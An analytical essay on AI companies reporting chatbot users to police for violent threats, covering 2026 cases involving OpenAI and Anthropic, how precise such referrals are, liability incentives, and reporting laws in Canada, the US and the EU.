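In a post on October 30, 2026, OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals but didn't give their outcomes or the types of threat, so the figure can't be used to measure accuracy. A trend would also be hard to interpret. If OpenAI reported 300 referrals next quarter, the cause could be more people planning violence, more users, better software or a lower threshold for referral. A lower threshold is a real possibility, because OpenAI had already loosened its criteria by February, according to O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government.

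The company's evidence that the referrals were disrupting plots is also weaker than it first appears. One of its two examples, the 36-year-old Brazilian farmer, left custody on August 13 after 54 days, so the police must have arrested him around June 20. OpenAI would have reported him before then, and so before the third quarter began on July 1. Unless it made a further report about him later, he isn't one of the 200. The Florida analyst who threatened his former girlfriend isn't either, because the police arrested him in May. The date of the referral in OpenAI's other example, a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, is unclear. It's possible that none of the third-quarter referrals has a publicly known outcome.

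OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report on the second half of 2026. It says the report will describe how it detects, investigates and responds to violence, with anonymized examples and "relevant data to support these findings." According to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of banned accounts or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. Anonymized examples could help readers see where the threshold is, but OpenAI will choose them. If it made 200 referrals, it could present a dozen successes whether its precision was 90% or 6%.

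OpenAI can measure mistakes much more easily in its software that estimates whether a user is under 18. Constantin reports that adults whom the software wrongly treats as teenagers can prove their age through an outside company. A user whom OpenAI wrongly suspects of planning a murder has no comparable document to show that the suspicion is wrong. A wrong suspicion can affect a user even without a police referral, because since July OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

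### What happened to the people reported

Six cases from 2026 are known in enough detail to compare.

| User and company | Alleged threat | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Florida analyst (OpenAI) | To kill his former girlfriend | Guilty plea and eight years' probation |
| Brazilian farmer (OpenAI) | To kill his son and attack police | 54 days in custody, then release with conditions; denies guilt |
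| Florida woman (Anthropic) | To shoot up a sheriff's office | Felony charge; no reported verdict |
| User with a claimed rifle (Anthropic) | To attack Anthropic's chief executive | No arrest or charge as of September 4 |
| User with claimed explosives (Anthropic) | To bomb Anthropic's headquarters | Unclear whether police arrested anyone |
| Oklahoma man (Anthropic) | To bring a pistol to Anthropic's office | No reported arrest |

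The evidence is strongest against the analyst because it goes well beyond his ChatGPT conversations. According to 凤凰网's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on The Palm Beach Post, his girlfriend left him in March 2026 and tried to block him, but he kept calling and texting her from temporary numbers. Over two months, he told ChatGPT that he would wait outside her gym with flowers and, if she refused to take him back, shoot her and then himself. He said she didn't know about the threats.

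OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the chats to the county sheriff about six days before his arrest on May 29. Detectives compared the chats with screenshots of texts he had sent the woman, found the same pattern of behavior and concluded that the threat was credible. The police added new information, which a second reviewer at OpenAI could not have done. On August 13 he pleaded guilty to stalking, making threats and using a communications device to commit a felony. The judge withheld adjudication, meaning that the court sentenced him without formally convicting him. He must wear an ankle monitor for two years and stay away from her and from guns.

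His plea doesn't establish that he would have killed the woman, but that may not matter much to her. A referral can be valuable even if it doesn't prevent a killing. She was in contact with a man who was stalking her and had described her murder in detail, and she learned about the description only because someone reported him.

The farmer's case is harder to assess. Rijo reports that over two months the farmer allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son. OpenAI informed the FBI, which forwarded the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Since his release, the farmer has had to wear an electronic bracelet and may not approach his son. These conditions suggest that the authorities still consider him a possible danger, but they are precautions and don't establish whether he meant what he allegedly said. If he didn't, he spent almost two months in custody because of a mistake.

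Little is known about the Florida woman beyond her messages and her explanation that she used Claude as a diary. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she was charged with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that deputies arrested her at home, but no account so far describes a weapon or other preparations found there.

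### Threats that Anthropic's own staff doubted

Most of what is known about the other three cases comes from The San Francisco Standard, a local news site. On September 4 it reported on the Claude user who claimed to have bought a rifle and to have the chief executive in his sights. It later examined a wider set of police records. According to Focal News' summary of the findings, *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), Anthropic reported threats against its executives and employees to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026. Five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or with the company's support service. Each time, Anthropic gave the police identifying information, such as a name, phone number or billing address.

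On July 29, a user told Claude that they would bring 20 pounds of explosives to Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon, and told it to call 911. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic reported the threat the next day. The analyst who spoke to the police didn't consider it credible, since no attack had occurred, and said the offices were closed that week. The report would have come too late to stop a real attack, so either the reviewers dismissed the danger early or the process was too slow for an attack planned within hours.

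In June, the Oklahoma man wrote to the support chat because he was angry about a refund and couldn't reach a human. Anthropic's security employee checked his background, found a history of violence and believed the threat, even though the company has no office in Oklahoma. The man admitted to the Standard that he wrote the threat, and said that Anthropic had done what it was supposed to do and that he still uses Claude. If he does, Anthropic considered him dangerous enough to report to the police but didn't ban him. It did ban the user who claimed to have a rifle, although the employee who reported that user wasn't worried about him.

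That employee told the police he wasn't afraid for his own safety but wanted the incident documented. Anthropic called the report an example of its safeguards "working as intended." They may have worked as the company intended even if the man was joking, as he says, because a report made to leave a record requires far less certainty than one that asks officers to stop an attack. Anthropic also had reason to be cautious, because days after the rifle messages, guards reportedly stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed.

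The investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw is much more critical and calls Anthropic's approach "pre-crime" policing. He points out that the company refused to show police the rifle messages, citing its internal policy. Officers had the company's description of a threat and the user's identity, but couldn't judge the wording or context themselves.

Boguslaw also cites Anthropic's statement to The Wall Street Journal that it tracks over time people whose behavior worries it. It was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported. This could make its reports more accurate, because someone who has written threatening emails and then threatens staff through Claude is more worrying than someone who has done only one of these. But the results may not apply to ordinary users, because Anthropic knows much more about people who threaten Anthropic than about a user who threatens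 an ex-wife.

### What the cases imply about precision

If the allegations are accurate, all six users wrote something a reasonable reader would call a threat, so by that loose standard the companies were right every time. Only the analyst's case includes strong public evidence of threatening behavior outside the chat. The Oklahoma man's history of violence makes his threat more worrying, but it isn't evidence that he was preparing to travel to San Francisco. For the other four, the public evidence is too limited to show whether they meant it. The number of people with real intent could be anywhere from one to six.

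Even if all six outcomes were known for certain, six referrals would be too few to estimate precision well. If the six were chosen at random, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 64% if one was right, and from 54% to 100% if all were.

The six cases are far from a random sample. The first three became news because of an arrest. The other three became known through police records or reporting on those records, and none has a confirmed arrest. We would expect this pattern if many referrals lead to no arrest and the press mostly hears about the dramatic ones. But all three threats in the second group were against Anthropic itself, and the difference could also arise because a company may report threats against its own staff more readily than threats against strangers.

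Anthropic's reports show that a company sometimes refers cases to the police that its own staff think are probably harmless. A referral therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the company considers an attack more likely than not. Referral counts from different companies are also hard to compare, because one company's 200 reports might cover only threats that reviewers believed, while another's might include doubtful ones sent for the record.

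### The data that would settle it

A company could answer most of these questions without publishing anyone's chats.

| Data to publish | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Number of users flagged, reviewed, escalated, banned and referred | How many people each stage affects |
| Separate judgments by two reviewers on the same cases | How much depends on who reads a chat |
| Outside specialists' ratings of a random sample of dismissed cases | How many alarming cases reviewers drop |
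| Time from message to flag, review and referral | Whether the police hear in time |
| Referrals by type of threat and by the reviewer's estimate of risk | Which base rate applies, and whether the estimates are realistic |
| What the police found and did after each referral | Precision, and harm to the people reported |

The counts should all use the same unit, preferably people. Reviewers have to record their estimates before anyone knows the outcome. If about half of the users they rate as 50% likely to have real intent turn out to have it, the estimates are well calibrated and a company can set a meaningful threshold. If only 5% do, the reviewers are overestimating the risk.

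Police follow-up matters most for judging whether referrals were accurate. Both the company and the police have an interest in calling a referral a success, so an outside group should sort the referrals, using rules written in advance. It could sort them by whether investigators found a weapon or other preparations, threats made outside the chat, or nothing beyond the messages. The records should also show when the company identified the wrong person, when nobody followed up, and when officers detained or injured someone. Finding nothing wouldn't prove that a user was harmless, so the results should list undecided cases separately.

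There are already enough referrals to produce a useful estimate. If investigators followed up 200 referrals and found independent evidence of intent in 100, the true share would probably lie between 43% and 57%. Missing replies from police would be a bigger problem than the sample size. If police replied about only 120 of the 200 and found such evidence in 60, the share among all 200 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A company that published only the 60 cases with evidence of intent would leave out what readers most need, which is the number of referrals it made and the number of replies it received.

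## How reporting duties affect the number of false alarms

The financial cost of mistakes affects how readily a company refers users to the police. If a court can make the company pay for an attack it failed to report, but nobody can make it pay for sending officers to the home of a harmless user, such as a novelist, it saves money by reporting doubtful cases. It then reports more people, and a smaller share of them are dangerous.

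### How liability moves the threshold

Suppose a case has a probability p of being real. M is what the company expects to pay if it stays silent about a real planner, F is what it pays for reporting a harmless person, and c is the cost of preparing a report. Reporting is cheaper than silence when pM > (1 − p)F + c, so the referral threshold is:

p* = (F + c) / (M + F)

In the earlier example of sequential review, the software flagged about a million accounts, the first reviewer kept 10,720 of them, and the specialist kept 776. Suppose a report costs $500 to prepare. Suppose also that one planner in ten attacks and each attack leads to $50 million in damages, so failing to report a real planner costs $5 million on average. The table shows what the company would do if it cared only about money.

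| Cost to the company of a false report | Referral threshold | Accounts reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.01% | 1,000,900 | 0.09% |
| $50,000 | 1% | 10,720 | 6.7% |
| $100,000 | 2% | 776 | 74% |

If false reports cost nothing beyond the $500 that every report costs, the company should report even the accounts its first reviewer dismissed, and it would have no reason to employ reviewers. About one in 5,500 of the dismissed accounts belongs to a planner, so not reporting them costs $909 per account on average, which is more than the cost of a report.

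These dollar figures are invented, and false reports also hurt a real company in ways other than legal penalties, such as bad publicity and lost users. OpenAI's concern about the distress of an unnecessary police visit suggests that it gives such harms some weight, but they are harder to quantify than the legal damages after a massacre.

Extra reports can also make the police less effective. If officers could investigate only 1,000 reports a year and had to choose them at random because they couldn't tell which were the most serious, they would find all 576 planners if the 776 accounts were reported. They would find about 67 planners if the 10,720 were reported, and about one if the million were. The economist Előd Takáts called this problem "crying wolf" in a 2007 paper for the International Monetary Fund on banks and money laundering.

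### Reports from banks

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. They can be penalized heavily if their controls fail, and in 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion. The law protects banks from customers' lawsuits over these reports and forbids them to tell the customer. A wrongly reported customer therefore seldom finds out and has little chance of compensation, which keeps F close to zero.

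US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their reporting in 2017. Their software raised about 16 million alerts that year, from which they filed about 640,000 reports, or 4%. Among the banks that tracked outcomes, a median of about 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Europol estimated in 2017 that European authorities investigated only about 10% of such reports further.

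These percentages probably understate how useful the reports are, because police can search the database without contacting the bank. A report that nobody needed in 2017 may also help a fraud investigator in 2020. In a GAO survey of six federal agencies, an estimated 72% of investigators used bank reports between 2015 and 2018. The banks' lobby also has an interest in making the system look wasteful.

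The low percentages also don't prove that penalties caused them, because money laundering would be hard to recognize under any law. Takáts had somewhat better evidence. American banks filed more reports after fines rose, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. But prosecutors may have had other priorities after September 11, so this fits his theory without establishing it.

Storing a weak report about a bank transfer for later use does little harm to the person reported, at least if nobody closes the account. But a weak report about a planned murder is useful mainly if officers act on it soon, which is also when it can do the most harm to the person reported.

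### Reports of child abuse material

US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the national clearinghouse once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. Since 2024, a large company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offense. Companies have broad protection from lawsuits over the reports they make.

The clearinghouse forwards many reports to other countries, and German police publish how many concern a possible crime under German law.

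| Year | Reports received in Germany | Relevant to criminal law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 136,000 | 90,000 | 66% |
| 2023 | 180,000 | 89,000 | 50% |
| 2024 | 206,000 | 106,000 | 52% |

German police received about 44,000 more reports in 2023 than in 2022, but the number of relevant reports did not rise. The higher American fines can't explain this, because they came later. Companies may have started scanning more services or used less accurate software.

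Other countries have reported lower shares. Swiss federal police have said about 80% of the reports they received had no criminal relevance. Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020, confirmed abuse material in 852 (20%) and classed 471 (11%) as false positives, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The three countries can't be ranked by these numbers, because their laws differ and reports can be irrelevant for different reasons. The picture may show an adult, be legal where the user lives, or come with too little information to identify anyone.

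In 2024, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that American police officers struggled to tell which of the reports they received would lead to a child in danger. Many reports lacked basic information or concerned memes that people had shared out of outrage or as a bad joke. Estimates of the share of reports that led to an arrest ranged from about 5% to 8%. When a company didn't state that an employee had looked at a reported file, police often needed a warrant to open it.

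OpenAI made 126,597 child-safety reports to the clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. It later made just over 200 violence referrals a quarter. At that rate, it would make about 400 in half a year, or roughly one for every 300 child-safety reports. The legal duty to report is only part of the reason for this difference. Anthropic has the same duty and reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, so the number of users and what they can upload must also matter a great deal. Also, far more people probably share abuse material than plan killings.

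Known images are also much easier to recognize than intent, because software can match them against a list. New images are harder to judge, as the San Francisco father's case shows. Possessing such an image is usually a crime in itself, while a threat matters mainly because of a crime that hasn't happened yet. Relevance rates were roughly 20% to 66% in this easier field, which gives reason to doubt that a duty to report threats would produce accurate reports, although the rates don't predict how precise those reports would be.

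### What American and European law allows or requires

No general federal law in the United States requires a chatbot company to report a threat. The Stored Communications Act restricts when certain online services may give the contents of messages to the government without legal process. It allows disclosure if the provider believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires it without delay. This exception permits a report but doesn't require one, and it protects companies that make honest mistakes.

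The act's wording fits a user who says he is driving to a school better than it fits the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. How the act applies to chatbots is also unsettled. It was written for services that carry or store messages between other people, but a chatbot company is arguably a party to the conversation, so it may be freer to disclose what was said.

In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This includes crimes that are likely to happen but haven't happened yet. Article 18 doesn't require the threat to be imminent, and "suspicion" is a lower standard than OpenAI's test of credible and imminent risk. Fines under the act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

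This duty's reach over private chats depends on whether a chatbot is a hosting service, which stores information at a user's request. A public link to a shared conversation fits that definition fairly well, but a private exchange is less clear because the company both stores the user's messages and generates the replies. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the act, which suggests it accepts that the act applies to some of its services, but not necessarily to every chat. The act also rules out any general obligation to monitor, so a company covered by Article 18 has to report only what it happens to learn.

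### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced its proposal four months after the killings. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media and chatbot services. The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, but the bill would not directly require chatbot companies to do so.

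Those guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This is a low standard because it requires only grounds to suspect a risk and doesn't mention imminence. The Commission could still choose narrower circumstances, and it would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression.

Companies would also have to submit a digital safety plan describing their criteria and processes, "if any," for notifying police. The plan would state how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The public version would omit the circumstances and anything else that could prejudice an investigation. Researchers accredited by the Commission could request other data, but not those circumstances. The bill does not specifically require companies to find out what came of their notifications,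 so Canadians could learn how many reports were made but not how many were right. The government could add that requirement by regulation.

Under the bill, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or C$10 million, whichever is greater, and each day a violation continues counts separately. The fine for disobeying an order from the Commission can reach 5% or C$20 million.

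Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which is campaigning against the bill, argues in the Epoch Times that vague duties and large fines will push companies to send false positives to the police. The bill's text only partly supports this. The fines apply to breaches of the act, its regulations and the Commission's orders, so a company that ignored the notification guidelines would not automatically break the law. However, a judge in a negligence case could treat the guidelines as the standard a careful company should meet, and future regulations could add duties concerning users who express violent intent.

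Neilson's argument about monitoring is stronger. The bill does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, but a chatbot can't interrupt everyone who expresses violent intent unless software checks what everyone writes. The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not chatbot conversations, although Geist had argued for treating the two alike.

The bill's rules for social networks include two safeguards against false positives. When the Commission judges how well a network labels AI-generated images, it must consider whether the network avoids labeling real ones by mistake. Networks also need not take measures that unreasonably limit expression. The chatbot sections contain neither safeguard, so a company that interrupts too many harmless writers faces less legal risk than one that misses a threat.

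The bill is not yet law. Geist (2026) reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the heritage committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November, and that the government had left dozens of key issues to later regulations. By December 5, one day of public testimony remained and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. The debate has mostly been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. After the bill passes, the cabinet must appoint the Commission before anyone can write the police guidelines, according to the law firm Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026).

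### American state bills

State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Twelve states have passed laws on "companion" chatbots, which can sustain something like a relationship with a user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, list the laws in New York, California and Hawaii as already in force. The other nine take effect in 2027.

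*Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (MultiState, 2026) found that every state companion chatbot law enacted by mid-2026 required companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and that Connecticut and Rhode Island extended their protocols to cover harm to others or imminent violence. A false positive under a referral rule usually means that someone sees a hotline number they didn't need, so legislators can tolerate many more false positives than under a rule that sends police.

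A California bill would go further by requiring chatbots to respond in two steps to statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026). The chatbot would show a warning and a crisis line after the first statement. If the user made another within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had read the exchange in context, decided what to do and written down the reasons. Telling the authorities would be one of the moderator's options. The Assembly had passed the bill by May 21, according to LegiPlex's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

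Several parts of this design discourage false alarms. The software would have to use context as well as keywords. Waiting for a repeated statement would filter out many isolated errors, but not repeated ones, such as those set off by a novelist's daily writing. The company would also have a financial reason to reduce mistakes, because it would have to pay someone to read each case before the user could continue. However, a harmless user might wait a long time if the moderators had a backlog.

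The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from the American privacy group EPIC, would prevent companies from giving police access to chats without a proper warrant and would require them to publish safety statistics. Unless a state that adopted it added an emergency exception, a company might be unable to report even an explicit plan to police quickly.

### Lawsuits over failures to report

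Courts could create a reporting duty before any legislature does. OpenAI and Sam Altman face 37 claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Survivors allege that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reported. British Columbia is also suing for money for a replacement school and mental health care, and for a court order changing how OpenAI handles chats that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

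OpenAI has asked the courts to dismiss the cases. It argues that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also points out that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. This record helps OpenAI answer the claim that its product encouraged her, but may weaken the company's defense against the claim that it should have reported her, because a plaintiff can ask why so many refusals didn't lead anyone to review the account again.

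The comparison with therapists comes from the Tarasoff case. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) argues that giving AI companies a duty to protect or warn could clarify a confused area of law. According to Lawfare, where the essay first appeared, 29 states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 only permit it, and four have no such rule. A permissive rule would legally protect AI companies that report but let them stay silent about weak cases.

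Holding companies liable for what they knew can also lead them to screen users less. Lior recounts in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* that a father suing Google over his son's suicide says the company had flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks. Those flags are now evidence against Google, and they would not exist if it had never screened the account. A company worried about such cases could report everything it flags, which would lower precision, or flag less, which would lower sensitivity.

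No court has yet settled the question, but the prospect of damages may already affect decisions. OpenAI began loosening its criteria before the killings, so these lawsuits can't have prompted the change, but they give the company a reason not to tighten the criteria again.

### Arguments for and against a duty

The best argument for a reporting duty is consistency. The same message might now lead to a police report from one company and only a ban from another. Anthropic has reported a threat that its employee didn't fear. OpenAI's leaders decided against reporting an account that worried some of their staff. Under a public rule, users and police would know what to expect, and a company could not change the rule whenever it became inconvenient.

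On December 3, 21 American prosecutors asked the main AI companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams. They complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting police about users who indicate a plan to harm others (Associated Press, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, ABC News, 2026). A crisis team is a useful alternative to police because a false report to it does less harm than one that brings armed officers.

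Opponents of a reporting duty argue that it would make every company consistently report too much. When the law leaves the decision to a company, the company can defend its own judgment. Once the law can punish a failure to report, its lawyers will advise reporting doubtful cases, and banks' experience suggests they would find many. Small companies would have the most reason to over-report, because they can't afford specialist reviewers or a large court judgment.

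Under American constitutional law, if the government requires a company to search private messages, a court may treat the company as a government agent and exclude evidence the company finds without a warrant. This is one reason the child-abuse law requires companies to report abuse material they know about but not to search for it. A threat-reporting law built the same way would let each company decide how much to screen, which would undermine the consistency its supporters want.

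### Rules that would limit over-reporting

Legislators could reduce these problems by judging a company on its process instead of on one missed attacker. Bill C-34 includes a due diligence defense, which protects a company from liability if it proves that it took proper care to prevent the violation. A reporting law could similarly protect a company whose trained reviewer read the conversation, applied a published standard and recorded why the case did not meet it. In the formula, this lowers M for careful decisions but not for a company that never reviewed the conversation.

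A law could also make reports more expensive. Takáts proposed lower fines for banks and a fee for each report. In the earlier example, a flat fee of $100,000 would reduce the number of accounts reported from about a million to 776, the same result as a $100,000 penalty for each false report. Unlike the penalty, a fee doesn't require anyone to decide which reports were false, which is often impossible with threats. But charging a company for warning the police about a murder would be hard to defend in public, and a small company might stay silent to save money. Requiring a person to read each case and write an explanation also makes reports more expensive, but is more useful because the work improves the report.

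Each report should include the surrounding conversation, the chatbot's replies and a note of what a person at the company has read. An office with threat-assessment training could receive reports from every company, discard the weak ones and send some to crisis teams. An intermediary alone isn't enough, since police in several countries still receive many irrelevant reports from the child-abuse clearinghouse. The office would need authority to reject poor reports and to tell companies what happened to the rest.

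People reported by mistake also need a way to clear their names, but today they may never learn that a report exists. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Irish police kept personal data even from reports they had found to be false positives. A law could require police and companies to delete such records after a fixed period and to tell the person about the report once any investigation is over. Companies would then have to answer to the people they wrongly reported.

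## What precision a company or a state would need

Whether a company should make a referral depends on the harm caused by missed attacks and false reports. Penalties for these errors influence the company's decision, but they don't account for harm for which no court would make it pay. A simple rule uses all these harms to calculate the lowest probability at which a referral does more good than harm. The same rule applies to milder steps, such as showing a crisis number, and harsher ones, such as an arrest.

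### When a referral does more good than harm

Let p be the probability that a case is real, C the harm of referring a harmless person, H the harm of an attack, and q the chance that referring a real planner prevents one. A referral then prevents harm of qH on average if the case is real and causes harm of C if it isn't. The company should refer the user when:

p × qH > (1 − p) × C

Solving for p gives:

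p > C / (C + qH)

Suppose an attack is 100 times as harmful as a false referral, and q is 20%. The threshold is 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8%, so the company should call the police even if the odds are nearly 20 to 1 that the user is harmless.

It is easy to overestimate q, because some planners would have given up anyway. If 40% of planners would attack and the police stop half of them, q is 20%. If only 10% would attack, as in the earlier example of users going quiet, q falls to 5% and the threshold rises to 17%.

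| Chance that a referral prevents an attack (q) | H is 10 times C | H is 100 times C | H is 1,000 times C | H is 10,000 times C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 67% | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% | 1% |

Anything that makes a false referral more harmful raises the threshold. If sending armed officers instead of a social worker doubles C, the threshold in the first row rises from 4.8% to 9%.

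The threshold applies to each case, so overall precision should be higher than the threshold. In the sequential review example, the first reviewer kept 10,720 accounts, of which 6.7% belonged to planners. At a threshold of 4.8%, referring all of them would do more good than harm. But the specialist then separated them into 776 accounts with a precision of 74% and 9,944 with a precision of 1.4%. Referring the larger group would do more harm than good, which a company could not tell from the 6.7% average alone.

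### Where the rule goes wrong

If H is large enough, the rule justifies reporting users at almost any precision. When an attack is 10,000 times as harmful as a false referral and q is 20%, the threshold is 0.05%. The hypothetical software's raw flags have a precision of 0.09%, so under the rule the company should report all million flagged users without reviewing their conversations. Someone worried about an engineered pandemic could defend a much larger H.

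The police couldn't visit a million homes, so q would fall sharply and the threshold would rise. But this protects harmless people only while the police are short of officers, and a state that hired enough would be free to visit everyone.

A legislature could instead set a minimum precision that applies however terrible the feared attack is. Germany's constitutional court did something similar when it required specific facts indicating a specific danger. With such a minimum, the police will sometimes not hear about a case that was worth a visit given the probability and severity of the attack. Criminal courts already accept a similar drawback when they acquit people who are probably guilty.

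The rule also adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. A person with intrusive thoughts may face the risk of a mistaken police visit every year, mostly for the protection of strangers. In the earlier example, a million distressed users each had a one in 5,000 chance of a false referral per year. If a law capped the risk for any such group at one in 50,000, the company would have to cut false referrals among them from 200 a year to 20. Compensation would also help, though it can't undo a visit that goes badly.

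The formula leaves out harm to people who really are dangerous. OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025) describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who became attached to a ChatGPT persona, threatened OpenAI's staff, and died when police shot him during a violent episode. His death didn't result from a company referral, but if a referral did lead to such a death, the formula would count the attack it prevented and not the death, even though a planner's life also matters.

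Screening also places a burden on everyone whose chats the software checks. In the sequential review example, with the values behind the 4.8% threshold, the 576 correct referrals prevent as much harm as 11,520 false referrals would cause. Subtracting the harm from the 200 false referrals leaves a net benefit equal to preventing the harm of 11,320 false referrals. That benefit would disappear if about 113,000 people became afraid to ask for help and each lost a tenth as much as a falsely referred person. Every referral could therefore pass the test while the program as a whole did more harm than good.

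### Different evidence for different actions

A company has options besides calling the police and doing nothing. The table applies the same formula to seven actions, with the harm of a police visit to a harmless person set to 1 and the harm of an attack set to 100. All the values are assumptions, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

| Action | Harm to a harmless user | Chance of preventing an attack | Probability required |
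|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious reply | 0.0001 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Crisis resource | 0.0005 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Human reading | 0.001 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Notice to a trusted contact | 0.2 | 10% | 2% |
| Ban | 0.1 | 2% | 4.8% |
| Police visit | 1 | 20% | 4.8% |
| Arrest | 50 | 60% | 45% |

At 0.09% precision, the software's raw flags are good enough for the first three actions and far too weak for the others. OpenAI's October 2026 changes fit this pattern. When recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that could be misused. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI is also working to apply the stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. Applying the limits without any such sign is defensible if the user loses only a few details about weapons, but less so if the software keeps mistaking an adult historian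 for a teenager.

Human reading has a low threshold because it can lead to a referral and, in this table, does the user little harm. Someone who considers a stranger reading their private thoughts a serious harm in itself might rate that harm at 0.1 instead of 0.001. The required probability would then be 1%, and the company couldn't justify reading the accounts its software flags.

A ban does less harm than a police visit but needs equally strong evidence here, because it is less likely to prevent an attack. Jesse Van Rootselaar opened a second account after OpenAI banned her first. In its letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI promised to get better at catching users who return. If better detection raised the chance that a ban prevents an attack from 2% to 10%, a ban would be justified at a precision of about 1%. It still wouldn't stop a user from moving to another company's chatbot.

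OpenAI announced in April 2026 that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact whom it could notify when they may need support. Parents with linked accounts already receive alerts about a teenager in acute distress. Such a notice may be kinder than a police visit, and the contact knows things that no reviewer does. But the notice may not arrive. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the parental alerts had failed. The contact may also be the intended victim. Van Rootselaar killed her mother first, so a company should check whom the user has threatened before it decides whom to notify.

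An arrest can do severe harm before a court rules. The Florida analyst who threatened his former girlfriend posted $100,000 bail and lost his job at an investment bank, 박 reported. He later pleaded guilty, but an innocent man could also lose his job after an arrest.

These thresholds compare each action with doing nothing. To choose between two actions, the company should use the differences between them:

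p > ΔC / (ΔC + Δq × H)

Here ΔC is the extra harm the harsher action does to a harmless person, and Δq is the extra chance that it prevents an attack. A police visit is better than doing nothing at a precision of 4.8%, but it is better than notifying a trusted contact only above 7.4%. An arrest is better than a visit only above 55%. A company that goes straight from banning users to reporting them to the police therefore reports some people it could have handled more gently.

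### What happened to the Parkland tips

A referral prevents nothing if the police mishandle it. On February 14, 2018, a former student killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI had already received two warnings about him, its deputy director told the Senate a month later (Bowdich 2018, *Statement of David Bowdich*).

The first tip came in September 2017 from a man in Mississippi. Someone using the name "Nikolas Cruz" had written on the man's YouTube page that he was going to be "a professional school shooter." An agent and a local officer interviewed the man, searched databases and public sources, decided they couldn't identify the writer, and closed the case after 16 days. According to the House Oversight Committee, they could have asked YouTube for help but expected federal prosecutors to refuse to support the request.

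In January 2018 a close friend of the Cruz family called the FBI's tip line. She told the operator that Cruz had bought several weapons, had threatened his mother with a rifle, was mutilating small animals and wanted to kill people. She feared he would shoot up a school. The operator found the closed case from Mississippi and consulted a supervisor. They closed the tip without sending it to a field office. The committee found that the operator had not asked the standard probing questions. Bowdich conceded that the FBI should have done more, but said nobody will ever know whether an investigation would have prevented the shooting.

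A chatbot company could have avoided the failure to identify Cruz, because it usually has a user's email address, phone number or payment details. The January failure is more worrying for supporters of reporting, because a detailed, correct referral could fail in the same way. The caller named the right person and the right kind of attack, and two independent warnings should have counted for much more than one.

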